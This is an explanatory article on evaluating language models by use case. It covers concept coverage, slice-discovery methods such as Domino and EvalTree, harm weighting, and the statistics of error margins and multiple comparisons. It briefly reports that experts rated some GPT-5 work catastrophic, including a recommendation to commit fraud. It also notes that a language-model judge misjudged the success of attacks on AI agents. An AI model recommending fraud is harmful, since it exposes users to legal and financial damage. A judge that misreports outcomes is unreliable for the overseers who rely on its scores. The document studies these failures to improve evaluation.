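Suppose a benchmark has three items, and a concept for lengths of time has activations of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 on them. If the model gets the first item wrong and the other two right, its accuracy is 0.67 but its performance on the concept is 0.2. For a whole suite, the researchers average coverage and performance over the benchmarks. If a benchmark never activates a concept, they count its coverage as zero and leave it out of the performance average.

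They applied this to ten benchmarks:

- **Factual accuracy:** Vectara and Natural Questions
- **Maths:** GSM8K and MATH
- **Reasoning:** AGI Eval, LogicBench, Social IQA and WinoGrande
- **Ethics and bias:** BBQ and CrowS-Pairs

Most concepts had little coverage, but a few, including discussion of English Premier League football, had very high coverage. The suite entirely missed 314 concepts (about 1% of the total), including regulatory compliance and an assistant explaining why it needs more information.

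High coverage of football doesn't mean that the suite tests knowledge of football, since a reading exercise about a match also activates the concept. Low coverage can mislead too, because the researchers measured activations on only the input text of these ten benchmarks, so concepts that occur mostly in an assistant's replies will look rare. This probably doesn't fully explain the low coverage of refusing inappropriate requests, which was also very low in a separate analysis of chatbot conversations that included the replies.

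Other gaps are easier to confirm. In SWE-bench, compilation and computer security had some of the lowest coverage, and none of its 12 source projects is a compiler or a security tool. In MMLU, a large set of exam questions, the method flagged the Arab Spring and the Cuban Missile Crisis as possibly missing. The researchers searched the questions and found nothing on either.

Low performance on a concept is harder to interpret, because the concept may happen to occur in the hardest items. The researchers tested one case. Qwen3-4B did badly on a concept for foreign languages and names, so they gave it the same logic problem with unnamed characters and with characters called Omar and Mahmoud. It was right in eight of ten attempts without names and three of ten with them. The sample is small, and without a version using English names, the experiment can't show whether the problem was foreign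 names or any names at all.

The method's main limit is that it can find only concepts the autoencoder represents, so it can miss the subjects a model has learned least about. If a model has learned nothing about Finnish tax law, for example, there may be no feature for it, and the analysis won't list it as a gap. A single concept can also appear in several use cases. "Cooking times" could come up when someone plans a dinner or edits a cookbook, so a person still has to work out which users a weakness affects. EvalTree groups items by the abilities they require, which is closer to dividing them by use case.

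### Choosing and weighting the groups

An evaluator has to decide whether groups may overlap, because their scores add up to the overall score only if each item belongs to exactly one group. In GDPval each task belongs to one occupation, but most tasks involve several of O\*NET's skills, so grouping them by skill produces overlapping slices. A practical solution is to use one set of non-overlapping groups for the totals and give each item extra labels for its setting, language, length and type of user. The evaluator can then look at slices by label without changing the totals.

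Group size also matters. A broad group such as MedHELM's administration category, which includes both scheduling and billing, can hide a failure in one of its parts. But a narrow group may have too few items to give a reliable score. GDPval has five public tasks per occupation, so one task changes an occupation's score by 20 points. Splitting a group makes sense when its parts would lead to different decisions, such as using the model for scheduling but not for billing, and each part has enough items.

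The ways people use a model change, so the groups have to change too. But new items can change a score even if the model stays the same. Grynets and colleagues compare two results only if the measure, dataset version and test conditions match. When the dataset changes, they start a new series of results, and they link it to the old one only if they have run models on both versions.

*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) adds use cases without changing earlier results. Its new set of 83 tasks, GDPWorks, adds 36 occupations to GDPval's 44. The new tasks take an expert a median of 4.0 hours, compared with 2.34 for GDPval, so mixing the two sets could lower a model's score even if the model had not got worse at anything. The researchers kept the new tasks separate and reported results only for GDPval's original 220 tasks.

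Finally, the evaluator has to choose the weights. Weighting by frequency shows how often users will meet an error, while weighting by harm shows how much damage the errors will do. Take the new model from the translation example and the company where 40% of requests are for translation. Suppose that a mistake about tax does ten times as much harm as any other mistake:

| Use case | Requests | Error rate | Errors | Errors weighted by harm |
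|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 20 | 10% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Summarising | 30 | 16% | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Tax questions | 10 | 22% | 2.2 | 22.0 |
| Translation | 40 | 50% | 20.0 | 20.0 |

Translation produces by far the most errors. Tax produces only 2.2 errors per 100 requests but causes slightly more harm. Tax becomes the bigger problem once a tax error counts about nine times as much as a translation error. The weights are a judgement, so the evaluator should publish them with the group scores to let others substitute their own.

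A single weight per use case also treats every error in it as equally bad. Patwardhan and colleagues asked new experts to rate GPT-5's work on tasks where it had lost to a professional. About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", for mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud, and about 26% were for work the experts judged unfit for use. Most often, they rated the work usable but weaker than the professional's, and in 23% of cases they preferred GPT-5's version. Two use cases with the same failure rate could therefore carry very different risks, so an evaluator who wants to weight by harm needs experts to read at least some of the failed answers.

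## How can weak areas that nobody named in advance be found?

A list of use cases leaves out any weak area that nobody thought of. In the assistant example, the new model got 33 of its 150 tax questions wrong. Suppose 40 of the questions were about people who moved abroad partway through the year, and the model got 20 of those wrong. It would score 50% on those questions and 88% on the rest. A developer couldn't see this gap from the overall tax score of 78%, and would find it only if someone had thought to label the questions by residence.

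Slice discovery is the search for weak areas that nobody named in advance, using a model's results. A slice is useful only if the model makes unusually many errors on it and its items share something that a person can put into words. The first condition is trivial on its own, because the 33 wrong answers already form a group with an error rate of 100%. The hard part is finding a group that is also coherent, meaning that one description fits its items, and then checking that the model does badly on everything the description covers.

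### Grouping similar mistakes

Weak areas are harder to find in images and free text, which have no columns to sort by. In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) give the example of programs that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Some learned to look for a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. They often missed collapsed lungs in patients without a drain, who may not have been treated yet. Hospital records don't always note whether an X-ray shows a drain, so a developer can't simply sort the images by it.

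Domino, the researchers' program, first turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar images close together. It uses networks trained on images paired with text, so phrases have embeddings in the same space. It then sorts the images into slices using each image's embedding, its correct label and the model's prediction. To do this, it looks for the slices that make the data as a whole most likely, where

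likelihood of an image = sum over the slices of P(slice) × P(embedding | slice) × P(label | slice)^γ × P(prediction | slice)^γ

The exponent γ sets how much weight Domino gives to the label and the prediction when it groups images. At zero, Domino groups images by appearance alone. A larger γ brings together mistakes of the same kind, such as collapsed lungs that the model classified as healthy. Finally, to describe each slice, Domino takes the slice's average embedding, subtracts what is typical of its main class, and picks the closest of several thousand phrases.

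To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 cases with a known weak slice, for example by making one kind of image rare in the training data or by giving it wrong labels. Domino found the slice in 36% of them, while earlier methods found it in at most 23%. On photographs, Domino ranked the right name for the slice first in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the kind of slice.

Domino therefore missed the weak slice nearly two-thirds of the time, even though there was always one to find. Failing to find a weak slice is poor evidence that a model has no hidden weakness, and Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like theirs could give developers a false sense of security.

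A newer method, *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026), links the search more closely to how the model makes its predictions. It uses a concept bottleneck model, an image classifier that first predicts named concepts, such as a lake background, and then chooses a class using only those concepts. The method finds the concepts that most affect the model's predictions on the images it got wrong. It clusters those images by the model's confidence in these concepts, then describes each cluster by the concepts that most influence which images are placed in it.

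Konforti and colleagues compared the method with Domino and four others on datasets with known weak groups: birds on land or water, celebrity faces, cats and dogs indoors or outdoors, and sums of two handwritten digits. They checked how many of a slice's ten most typical images belonged to the known group, and what share of the whole slice did. These are the results for one of the two ways they trained the classifiers:

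| Dataset | Domino, top ten | CB-SLICE, top ten | Domino, whole slice | CB-SLICE, whole slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (Waterbirds) | 62% | 83% | 24% | 76% |
| Faces (CelebA) | 64% | 84% | 53% | 66% |
| Cats and dogs (MetaShift) | 86% | 91% | 40% | 86% |
| Digit sums (MNIST-Sum) | 41% | 100% | 2% | 95% |

The top ten images can make a slice look better than it is. On cats and dogs, 86% of Domino's top ten belonged to the known group, but only 40% of the whole slice did. K-means, a standard clustering method that doesn't use the model's errors, never scored above 16% on either measure in this test.

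Part of CB-SLICE's lead probably comes from clustering only the mistakes, since the other methods also have to handle images that the model got right. But CB-SLICE also found details that the known groups leave out. In the bird dataset, the known weak groups are land birds photographed on water and water birds on land. The model got about 80% of the land birds on water right, so the background can't fully explain its mistakes. In one slice, the model had wrongly judged land birds to be medium-sized, and about 94% of the images labelled medium-sized showed water birds.

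The method needs a model with this special structure and good labels for the concepts. An ordinary chat assistant has neither.

### A tree of abilities

Another approach is to have a language model sort the test items by the ability each one requires. In *EvalTree*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% on problems about counting combinations and arrangements, but 49.1% on those that use trigonometry to analyse geometric relationships.

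EvalTree builds its tree in four stages:

1. **Annotation:** A language model reads each item and its solution, and writes a short phrase describing the ability required.
2. **Embedding:** A second model turns each phrase into an embedding.
3. **Clustering:** K-means divides the items into between two and ten clusters, whichever number fits best. The program then divides each cluster in the same way, and continues until no further division helps.
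4. **Description:** Starting at the bottom of the tree, a language model summarises the abilities in each set of branches to describe the larger group they form.

Each group in the tree is a node, and the groups directly below it are its children. The scores aren't used to build the tree, so the same tree can be used for any number of models. Bohacek and colleagues, for instance, repeated the MATH analysis on their own five models for comparison.

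To find weaknesses, the user chooses an accuracy threshold, τ. At each node, a binomial test gives the probability that a model with a true accuracy of τ would get so few items right by chance. For a node with n items and k correct answers,

probability = sum over i from 0 to k of C(n, i) × τ^i × (1 − τ)^(n − i)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. If the probability is below 5%, the node counts as weak. The program reports a weak node if it has at least five items and if every child with at least 20 items is weak too. Otherwise it moves down to the children and applies the same rule. It stops along a branch once it has reported a node or the groups have become too small.

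Zeng and colleagues illustrate the rule with algebra. With invented numbers and a threshold of 60%, it works like this:

| Node | Items | Correct | Accuracy | Probability of so few correct | Weak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 100 | 48 | 48% | 1% | Yes |
| Child: basic operations | 40 | 30 | 75% | 98% | No |
| Child: abstract algebra | 60 | 18 | 30% | Below 0.01% | Yes |

The model is weak at algebra overall but good at basic operations, so the program moves down and reports abstract algebra instead of algebra as a whole, provided that the large groups below abstract algebra are also weak. A developer then knows not to spend time on basic operations. The search also continues below nodes that aren't weak, so it can find a weak area within a strong subject.

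The size limits are low. At a threshold of 40%, a group of five items is not reported as weak even if the model gets all five wrong, because a model with 40% accuracy would do that by chance 7.8% of the time. Six wrong out of six is enough, because the probability falls to 4.7%. A large tree involves many of these tests, and the program does not correct for their number, so some of the nodes it reports may appear weak only by chance.

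### Does the tree find real weaknesses?

Zeng and colleagues compared EvalTree with two earlier methods, TextDiff and QualEval. TextDiff prompts a language model with 50 items that the tested model failed and 50 that it solved, has it list 20 likely weaknesses, and keeps those on which the tested model scores lowest. QualEval makes a single list of 20 abilities, assigns each item to two of them, and reports the abilities on which the tested model scores lowest.

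The first comparison used items left out of the search. A language model picked out the items that fitted each reported weakness, and the researchers measured how well the tested model did on them. The tested model consistently did worst on the weaknesses EvalTree reported, both on MATH and on a collection of real chatbot requests. TextDiff reported matrices and determinants as a weakness of Llama 3.1 8B, but the model scored 60% on them, compared with 48.7% overall.

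A real model's weaknesses are unknown, so nobody can check whether a method has found them all. For the second comparison, the researchers invented a model with ten weaknesses of their choosing. It had a 70% chance of solving an ordinary item, and they multiplied this by a fixed factor for every weakness that the item touched. With a factor of 0.2, one weakness reduced the chance to 14% and two reduced it to 2.8%. These are the results for MATH with that factor, when each method reported ten weaknesses:

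| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalTree | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| TextDiff | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| QualEval | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

Precision is the average share of a reported weakness's items that belonged to a planted one. Recall is the average share of a planted weakness's items that the reported ones covered, and F1 combines the two. QualEval covered nearly everything because its descriptions were broad. For example, one planted weakness was solving polynomial equations with Vieta's formulas, which relate an equation's coefficients to its solutions. EvalTree reported a weakness with Vieta's formulas, while QualEval reported one with linear, polynomial and quadratic equations in general.

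EvalTree missed about a fifth of the weaknesses the researchers had planted, so a developer who most wants to avoid overlooking anything might still prefer a broader method. The test may also favour EvalTree, because the researchers wrote the planted weaknesses as descriptions of abilities, the form its tree uses.

The third comparison tested whether knowing a model's weaknesses helps to fix them. GPT-4o mini wrote 128 practice problems, with solutions, aimed at the weaknesses EvalTree had found, and the researchers trained a model on them. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 48.7% to 52.4% on MATH, and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B rose from 29.2% to 36.9% on DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science programming. The MATH gain was 2.5 times as large as the gain from training on the same number of general maths problems. Training guided by TextDiff or QualEval also helped less than training guided by EvalTree.

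This is good evidence that the weaknesses were useful for choosing training data. But the gains are in the overall score, so they don't show that the models improved most at the abilities EvalTree had named. How the tree divided the items also mattered. With a different clustering method, the trained model did about as well on MATH, at 52.9%, but reached only 33.4% on DS-1000.

EvalTree also cost less to run. When finding 20 weaknesses on MATH, TextDiff's language model use cost about 20 times as much as EvalTree's, and QualEval's about eight times as much. EvalTree makes one request per item and one per group, however many weaknesses it reports, while the other two methods cost more with each weakness they consider.

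All these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, most of them small, so we can infer little about today's assistants from the particular weaknesses, but the method doesn't depend on the model. *CRAFT* (2026) adapts the idea to long answers that graders mark against several criteria. It builds the tree from prompt-criterion pairs, so one answer can count as a success at one ability and a failure at another. It then generates training data for the weak abilities.

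### When the scoring is at fault

Zeng and colleagues also built a tree for Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. They ranked 64 models at every node and looked for nodes where strong models ranked unexpectedly low. At one node on ethical and inclusive communication in sensitive situations, the small models Zephyr-7B and Alpaca 13B ranked well above GPT-4 and Claude 2.1.

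The low ranking came from the voters' preferences. An automatic filter flagged 19.5% of the requests at this node as toxic, compared with 4.7% across the site. When only one of the two answers was toxic, voters at this node preferred it 86.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% across the site. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 often lost because they refused. A developer who treated the low ranking as a weakness and trained the model to fix it would have made the model more willing to write abuse.

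*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) found another scoring fault by grouping items by which models passed and failed them. Across 630 records of attacks on AI agents, the success rate a language-model judge gave differed by 73 to 100 percentage points from the rate when the attacks were actually run. With either method, a surprising group is a reason to read some of its answers before changing the model.

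### Categories suggested by a language model

A language model can also read the test items and suggest categories directly. *Language Models can Categorize System Inputs for Performance Analysis* (Sobhani, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) does this in three steps. One model proposes categories from batches of items. A second tries to match each category to 20 sample items, and the program drops the category if the match is too unclear for two or more of them. A third checks all the items against each remaining category and calculates the average score of those that belong to it.

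The researchers tried this on 770 votes between Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Opus, two models that people liked about equally. They used 30% of the votes to choose the categories and the other 70% to measure them. The split matters because a category may look bad in the first part only by chance, which is unlikely to happen again in the second.

Five categories remained after the selection. After a correction for testing five at once, only one, requests to make a text sound more professional, still differed significantly from the overall result. People preferred Llama 3 for 35% of these requests, compared with 52% of all requests. The differences in the other four categories, which included jokes and psychological insight, could be due to chance.

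On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, GPT-4o scored 60.5% overall and CodeLlama 70B scored 49.1%. But Sobhani and colleagues report that CodeLlama did better at network operations (39.0% to 37.3%) and at collecting data from websites (41.7% to 39.6%). These percentages fit CodeLlama solving 23 of 59 network tasks to GPT-4o's 22, and 20 of 48 website tasks to GPT-4o's 19, so each lead may rest on a single task. The more reliable finding is that GPT-4o scored more than 20 points below its own average in both categories, a difference that remained significant after correction.

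A third experiment, on the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K, is harder to interpret. Too few of the original problems fitted the weak categories, so Claude 3 Opus wrote 370 new ones. On the new problems about ages and dates, four Claude models scored between 51% and 60%, compared with 88% to 90% on the original benchmark. But the models may have done worse partly because the new problems were harder or had mistakes in the answer key. Testing them on new problems from categories where they did well would have helped to separate these effects from a real weakness.

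The sorting is also imperfect. People's judgments of whether a request from the voting data belonged to a category matched Claude 3 Opus's 83% of the time. Items in the wrong category blur the differences between categories, so a real weakness can look smaller than it is.

### Why a discovered slice can mislead

Many slice discovery methods end with a person working out what the items in a slice have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people draw the right conclusion. They trained a program to recognise objects in everyday photographs and ran two slice discovery methods, Domino and PlaneSpot, on the results for aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For comparison, they also picked sets of the program's mistakes at random.

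There were 60 sets, 20 from each source. Fifteen computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning each looked at 12 sets, seeing up to 20 photos from each. For each set, they described a kind of photo they thought the program did badly on and marked the photos that fitted their description. Three students saw each set, which produced 180 descriptions.

The researchers then searched for photos that matched each description, whether or not the program had got them wrong, and checked up to 40 by hand. They found enough photos to test 136 of the descriptions. A description counted as correct if the program's accuracy on the matching photos was more than 20 points lower than its accuracy on that kind of object in general.

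| Source of the photos | Correct descriptions | Photos that fitted the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Domino's slices were significantly better than a random selection of mistakes, but PlaneSpot's were not. About a quarter of the conclusions people drew from Domino's slices were wrong, as were about half of those from PlaneSpot's. A company that acted on a wrong conclusion could spend months collecting photos of snow for a program that already works well on them.

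Descriptions that fitted most of the photos in a slice were no more likely to be correct than average. Among the descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot slices that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photos, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of those slices. There was almost no correlation (0.08) between how many photos fitted and how far the program really fell short. Earlier studies had often treated a clear common theme among the photos as a sign that a method worked.

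For example, suppose this time that 50 of the 150 tax questions are about people who moved abroad, and that the new model gets 40 of them right. That is 80%, slightly better than its 78% on all the tax questions. A program that looks for similar mistakes could still return the ten wrong answers as a slice. Anyone who reads them will see that all ten are about moving abroad, and may wrongly conclude that the model is bad at such questions, because the slice leaves out the 40 it got right.

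People also described the same photos differently. All three students gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, and for 30% they gave three different ones. In one case of agreement, all three wrote that the program missed broccoli on pizza. If a team relies on one person's description of a slice, another person's description might well have led them to fix something else.

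The study was small and used one image program, so the exact percentages may not apply to language models. But the selection problem arises whenever a method picks out failures first and someone describes them afterwards, so it affects language models too.

### Testing everything the description covers

The obvious remedy is to turn the description into a test and apply it to every item, including those the model got right. This used to take a lot of work. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) looked at 20 popular projects on a site for sharing test results and found that developers mostly made slices from existing labels or simple features such as text length. Those are easy to calculate, but many suspected weaknesses depend on what the text means.

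Yang and colleagues give the example of a program that detects toxic comments and seems to wrongly flag harmless ones that mention Muslims. A search for "muslim" or "islam" misses relevant comments that refer to Saudi Arabia or Turkey instead. Their tool, SemSlicer, has a language model read every comment and decide whether it fits a given description. The developer can then calculate the error rate for the whole group. *VISLIX* (2025) offers a similar check for programs that detect objects in images. Users describe a slice in words, and the tool calculates the program's performance on it.

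*GH-ESD* (2025) also works on images and adds a stricter condition. It scores how well each item fits the description, and keeps the description only if errors become more common as the fit improves. One version requires a statistically significant rank correlation of at least 0.5. With the tax questions, one about a week's holiday in Spain would fit "moving abroad" weakly and one about emigrating would fit it strongly. If the model was wrong equally often on both kinds of question, moving abroad would probably not be the problem.

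Another remedy is to let the results influence how the items are divided, then check the groups on new items. EvalTree groups items by meaning alone, so a group can mix things the model does well with things it does badly. Chen, Li and colleagues, in *TIDE* (2026), also build a tree, but at each node a language model proposes several ways to divide the items without seeing any scores. The program then favours the division that best separates good results from bad ones. For a single model, it measures this as

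gain = variance in the whole group − weighted average of the variance in its parts

When answers are either right or wrong, the variance is accuracy × (1 − accuracy). If a model scores 75% on 100 items, the variance is 0.1875. Dividing the items into two halves with scores of 95% and 55% reduces the average variance to 0.1475, a gain of 0.04. If the halves score 76% and 74%, the gain is only 0.0001, even if the division seems sensible. With several models, the measure also favours divisions that reveal differences between the models. Very uneven divisions are penalised because they could otherwise isolate a handful of items that were answered wrongly by chance.

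Chen and colleagues tested five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on four benchmarks. They built the trees from half of the items and used the other half to check whether the weak groups ranked in the same order of severity. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. TIDE's correlations were between 0.70 and 1.00. EvalTree's ranged from −0.87 to 1.00, with a median of 0.35, so its ranking often did not hold on new items. Some of these rankings may cover only a few groups, though, and with four groups, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8.

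A stable order also doesn't mean the weaknesses are serious. For DeepSeek-V3.2 on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, TIDE's weak groups scored only 1.4 points below the overall score, while EvalTree's scored 12 points below. On BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, TIDE did better for every model and found groups that scored 20 to 33 points below the overall score.

The method can also reveal regressions. On DROP, a reading test that includes arithmetic, GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-5.4 were 0.7 points apart overall, but GPT-5.4 was 41.2 points worse at calculations with large numbers. The group may be small, since a difference of seven items out of 17 would produce that gap, and the gap was the largest of any group in the tree. A developer would therefore need to test both models on new large-number calculations before concluding that GPT-5.4 had lost the ability.

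## How many test items does each use case need?

At 80% accuracy, 100 items measure a use case's score to within about 8 points either way, and 400 items to within about 4. The number of items a developer needs depends on the smallest failure that would matter. A few dozen are enough to catch a collapse like the one in translation, but a developer needs thousands to catch a two-point drop in tax answers.

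### The margin of error for one group

Suppose a group's items are a random draw from all the questions that belong to its use case, and the model would get a share p of those questions right. Count each right answer as 1 and each wrong one as 0, so that the average is p. A right answer is 1 − p above the average and a wrong one is p below it. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the average, is

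variance of one item = p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

A group's score is the average of n such results. The variances of independent results add up, and dividing their total by n divides its variance by n². The score therefore has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, and its standard error is the square root of that:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 100 items and 80% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.16/100), or 4 percentage points. About 95% of random samples of items give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy, so the margin of error is about ±8 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many items, so it is about ±4 points with 400 items and ±2 with 1,600.

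To compare two versions of a model, add their squared standard errors and take the square root. These are the results for the assistant example, treating the two versions as if they had answered different items:

| Use case | Items | Change in points | Standard error of the change | Size of the change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 500 | +10 | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| Summarising | 250 | +4 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
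| Tax questions | 150 | −2 | 4.7 | 0.4 |
| Translation | 100 | −30 | 6.4 | 4.7 |
| All items | 1,000 | +2.7 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

If two versions are equally good, chance produces a change of more than 1.96 standard errors in only 5% of comparisons, so researchers usually call a change that large statistically significant. Chance would produce a change as large as the one in translation about three times in a million. The 95% interval for the change in tax runs from an 11-point fall to a 7-point gain, so the measured fall could be noise or a real decline.

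The overall gain of 2.7 points isn't significant either. If a developer released the new model because of this gain, they would be relying on much weaker evidence than there is that translation got worse.

The formula assumes that items are independent, but related items are not. If the 100 translation items came from 20 documents, and the results within each document always changed together, they would count as 20 items. The standard error of the change would grow from 6.4 to 14.3 points, and the fall would be 2.1 standard errors instead of 4.7. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, reports this effect in results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, which has many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the simple one. On MGSM, which has the same maths problems in several languages, it was 1.9 times as large. Miller recommends a clustered standard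 error, which accounts for how closely the results within each passage or problem agree.

Small groups of test items need a different confidence interval. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated benchmarks for which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 items, intervals that should have contained it 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. With very few items, the usual formula can give nonsensical results. If a model matches the professional on all five of GDPval's public tasks for an occupation, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, while the Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 57% to 100%.

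*Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) reports that a content moderation system wrongly flagged two of 12 harmless items whose language was unknown (17%) and four of 46 in English (9%). The Wilson interval for the first group runs from 5% to 45%. With so few items, the smallest gap the test could reliably detect is about 36 to 41 percentage points.

### Testing both versions on the same items

Some items are hard for every model. If two versions answer different items, one may do better because it happened to get easier ones. Giving both the same items removes much of that luck. When answers are either right or wrong, the standard error of the difference becomes

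standard error = √((share of items that exactly one version gets right − difference²) / n)

Suppose the new model fails eight tax questions that the old one got right, gets five right that the old one failed, and has the same result on the other 137. It is still three questions behind, but comparing the models question by question reduces the standard error from 4.7 points to 2.4. The difference still isn't significant, because 13 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as eight to five 58% of the time. Even losing three questions and gaining none wouldn't be significant, because three tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time.

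Pairing helps less when the models fail on different items. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) compares a Phi model and a DeepSeek model on 5,761 reasoning items. The models got 3,253 and 3,239 items right, but on 2,158 items only one of them was right. These counts imply that pairing lowers the standard error of the difference in accuracy only from 0.92 to 0.81 percentage points. Although their totals are close, the models differ widely on some tasks. Phi scored 39.2% on counting objects and DeepSeek scored 61.2%, while on the order of adjectives Phi led by 92.0% to 56.0%.

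The model also adds noise because it may answer the same question differently each time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this prediction noise, and calls the noise from the choice of questions data noise. On HumanEval's 164 programming problems, a typical pair of models with about 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired comparison. A paired comparison lowers this to 8 points, and a paired comparison that also averages many answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4. But averaging can't remove data noise, because even a hundred answers to one tax question are weak evidence of how the model will do on the next.

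A developer can work backwards from the smallest change worth detecting:

items needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the difference per item / change²

The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size. For a model that starts at 80%, the formula gives these approximate numbers. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the two versions' results, as Miller does in a worked example.

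| Fall to detect | Different items for each version | Same items for both |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 6,500 | 3,300 |
| 5 points | 1,100 | 550 |
| 10 points | 290 | 150 |
| 20 points | 80 | 40 |

The 150 tax questions are therefore enough to detect a ten-point fall, but nothing much smaller.

If human grading is the main cost, an AI judge can reduce the number of human grades needed. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) explains the standard method, in which the judge grades everything and people grade a random sample. For example, a judge might pass 84% of 2,000 conversations. On 100 of these that people also grade, the judge passes 85 and the people pass 79. The judge's pass rate is six points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate is 84% minus six points, or 78%. If the judge and the people disagree on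 ten of the 100, the standard error is about 3.1 points, compared with 4.1 points using the human grades alone.

### False alarms from many groups

Suppose a suite has 40 independent use cases, and the model's performance hasn't changed on any of them. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a change in each one, so the developer should expect two false alarms and has an 87% chance (1 − 0.95⁴⁰) of at least one. EvalTree's tests carry the same risk because they aren't corrected for multiple comparisons.

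The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 40 groups, a change counts only if its p-value (the probability that chance alone would produce a change at least that large) is below 0.125%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it also makes the test miss more real failures. For a group of 100 items that starts at 80%, the smallest significant fall in an unpaired test grows from about 12 points to about 20.

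*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) applied Holm's method, a slightly less strict version of the Bonferroni correction, to the scores of nine models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU. Ranking nine models involves 36 comparisons. After the correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were no longer significant, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.8-point lead over GPT-4o. Each of these three gaps is slightly more than two standard errors, so it would have been significant if tested alone. A paired test might have separated some of these models, but it requires results for each question, and only the overall scores were public.

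A developer who can tolerate a few false alarms can control the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which *GEMCo* (2026) uses to compare real and artificial counselling conversations. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank k for which

p-value at rank k ≤ (k / number of tests) × q

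It then flags every group up to that rank. The limit q is the highest acceptable false discovery rate, often 5% or 10%. Here are the seven smallest p-values from an invented test of 40 groups, where all the others are above 0.10:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit, q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.00125 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.0010 | 0.00125 | 0.0050 |
| 3 | 0.0040 | 0.00125 | 0.0075 |
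| 4 | 0.0070 | 0.00125 | 0.0100 |
| 5 | 0.0110 | 0.00125 | 0.0125 |
| 6 | 0.0300 | 0.00125 | 0.0150 |
| 7 | 0.0450 | 0.00125 | 0.0175 |

Without a correction, all seven groups trigger an alarm. Bonferroni keeps two of these alarms and Benjamini–Hochberg keeps five. With q at 5%, Benjamini–Hochberg would also keep only two, so its three extra alarms come from allowing a higher false discovery rate.

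A third option is to test every group at the ordinary 5% level and then retest the flagged ones on fresh items. An unchanged group has a 5% chance of being flagged and, if flagged, a 2.5% chance of showing a significant change in the same direction on the retest. The chance of both is 0.125%, which equals the Bonferroni limit for 40 groups. But retesting misses fewer real failures. If a drop is large enough for the first test to detect it 80% of the time, both tests detect it 64% of the time, while Bonferroni detects it only about a third of the time. The retest needs extra items, but only for the flagged groups.

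In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) measured the benefit of a second check by shuffling a model's errors at random, so that any pattern they found was false. Using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure alone, they found at least one pattern in 5% to 7% of runs. Requiring the pattern to reappear in a second set of items, with a gap of at least ten points, lowered that rate to about 1.5%.

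The second set came from splitting the existing items in half, which made real patterns hard to find. With 115 to 160 items in total, this method confirmed a real 15-point difference in error rates less than 10% of the time. Using new items for the second set avoids this problem because the first test can still use all the existing items.

### Why the worst-looking group improves

Developers tend to look first at the group with the lowest score, which is likely to be low partly by chance. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% in each of 40 groups, and each group has 100 test items. The lowest of the 40 scores will be about 71% on average. On fresh items, the same group will average 80% with no change to the model. If the developer retrained the model between the two tests, the training would seem to have added nine points even if it had no effect.

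Repantis and colleagues saw a similar change in real data. In half of their items from LongBench v2, a test of reading long documents, the error rate was 36 points lower on texts dense in names than on the rest, but in the other half it was only 5 points lower. They had checked 34 properties of the items, which made it more likely that at least one would show a large gap by chance.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) show in *SOTA or Luck?* that when models are ranked by score, the top scores also tend to be too high and the bottom scores too low, even if the benchmark is private. To estimate the inflation at the top, they repeatedly draw a smaller sample of tasks, rank the models on it, and measure how far the winner's score on the sample exceeds its score on the full benchmark. They then scale the result to the full benchmark's size.

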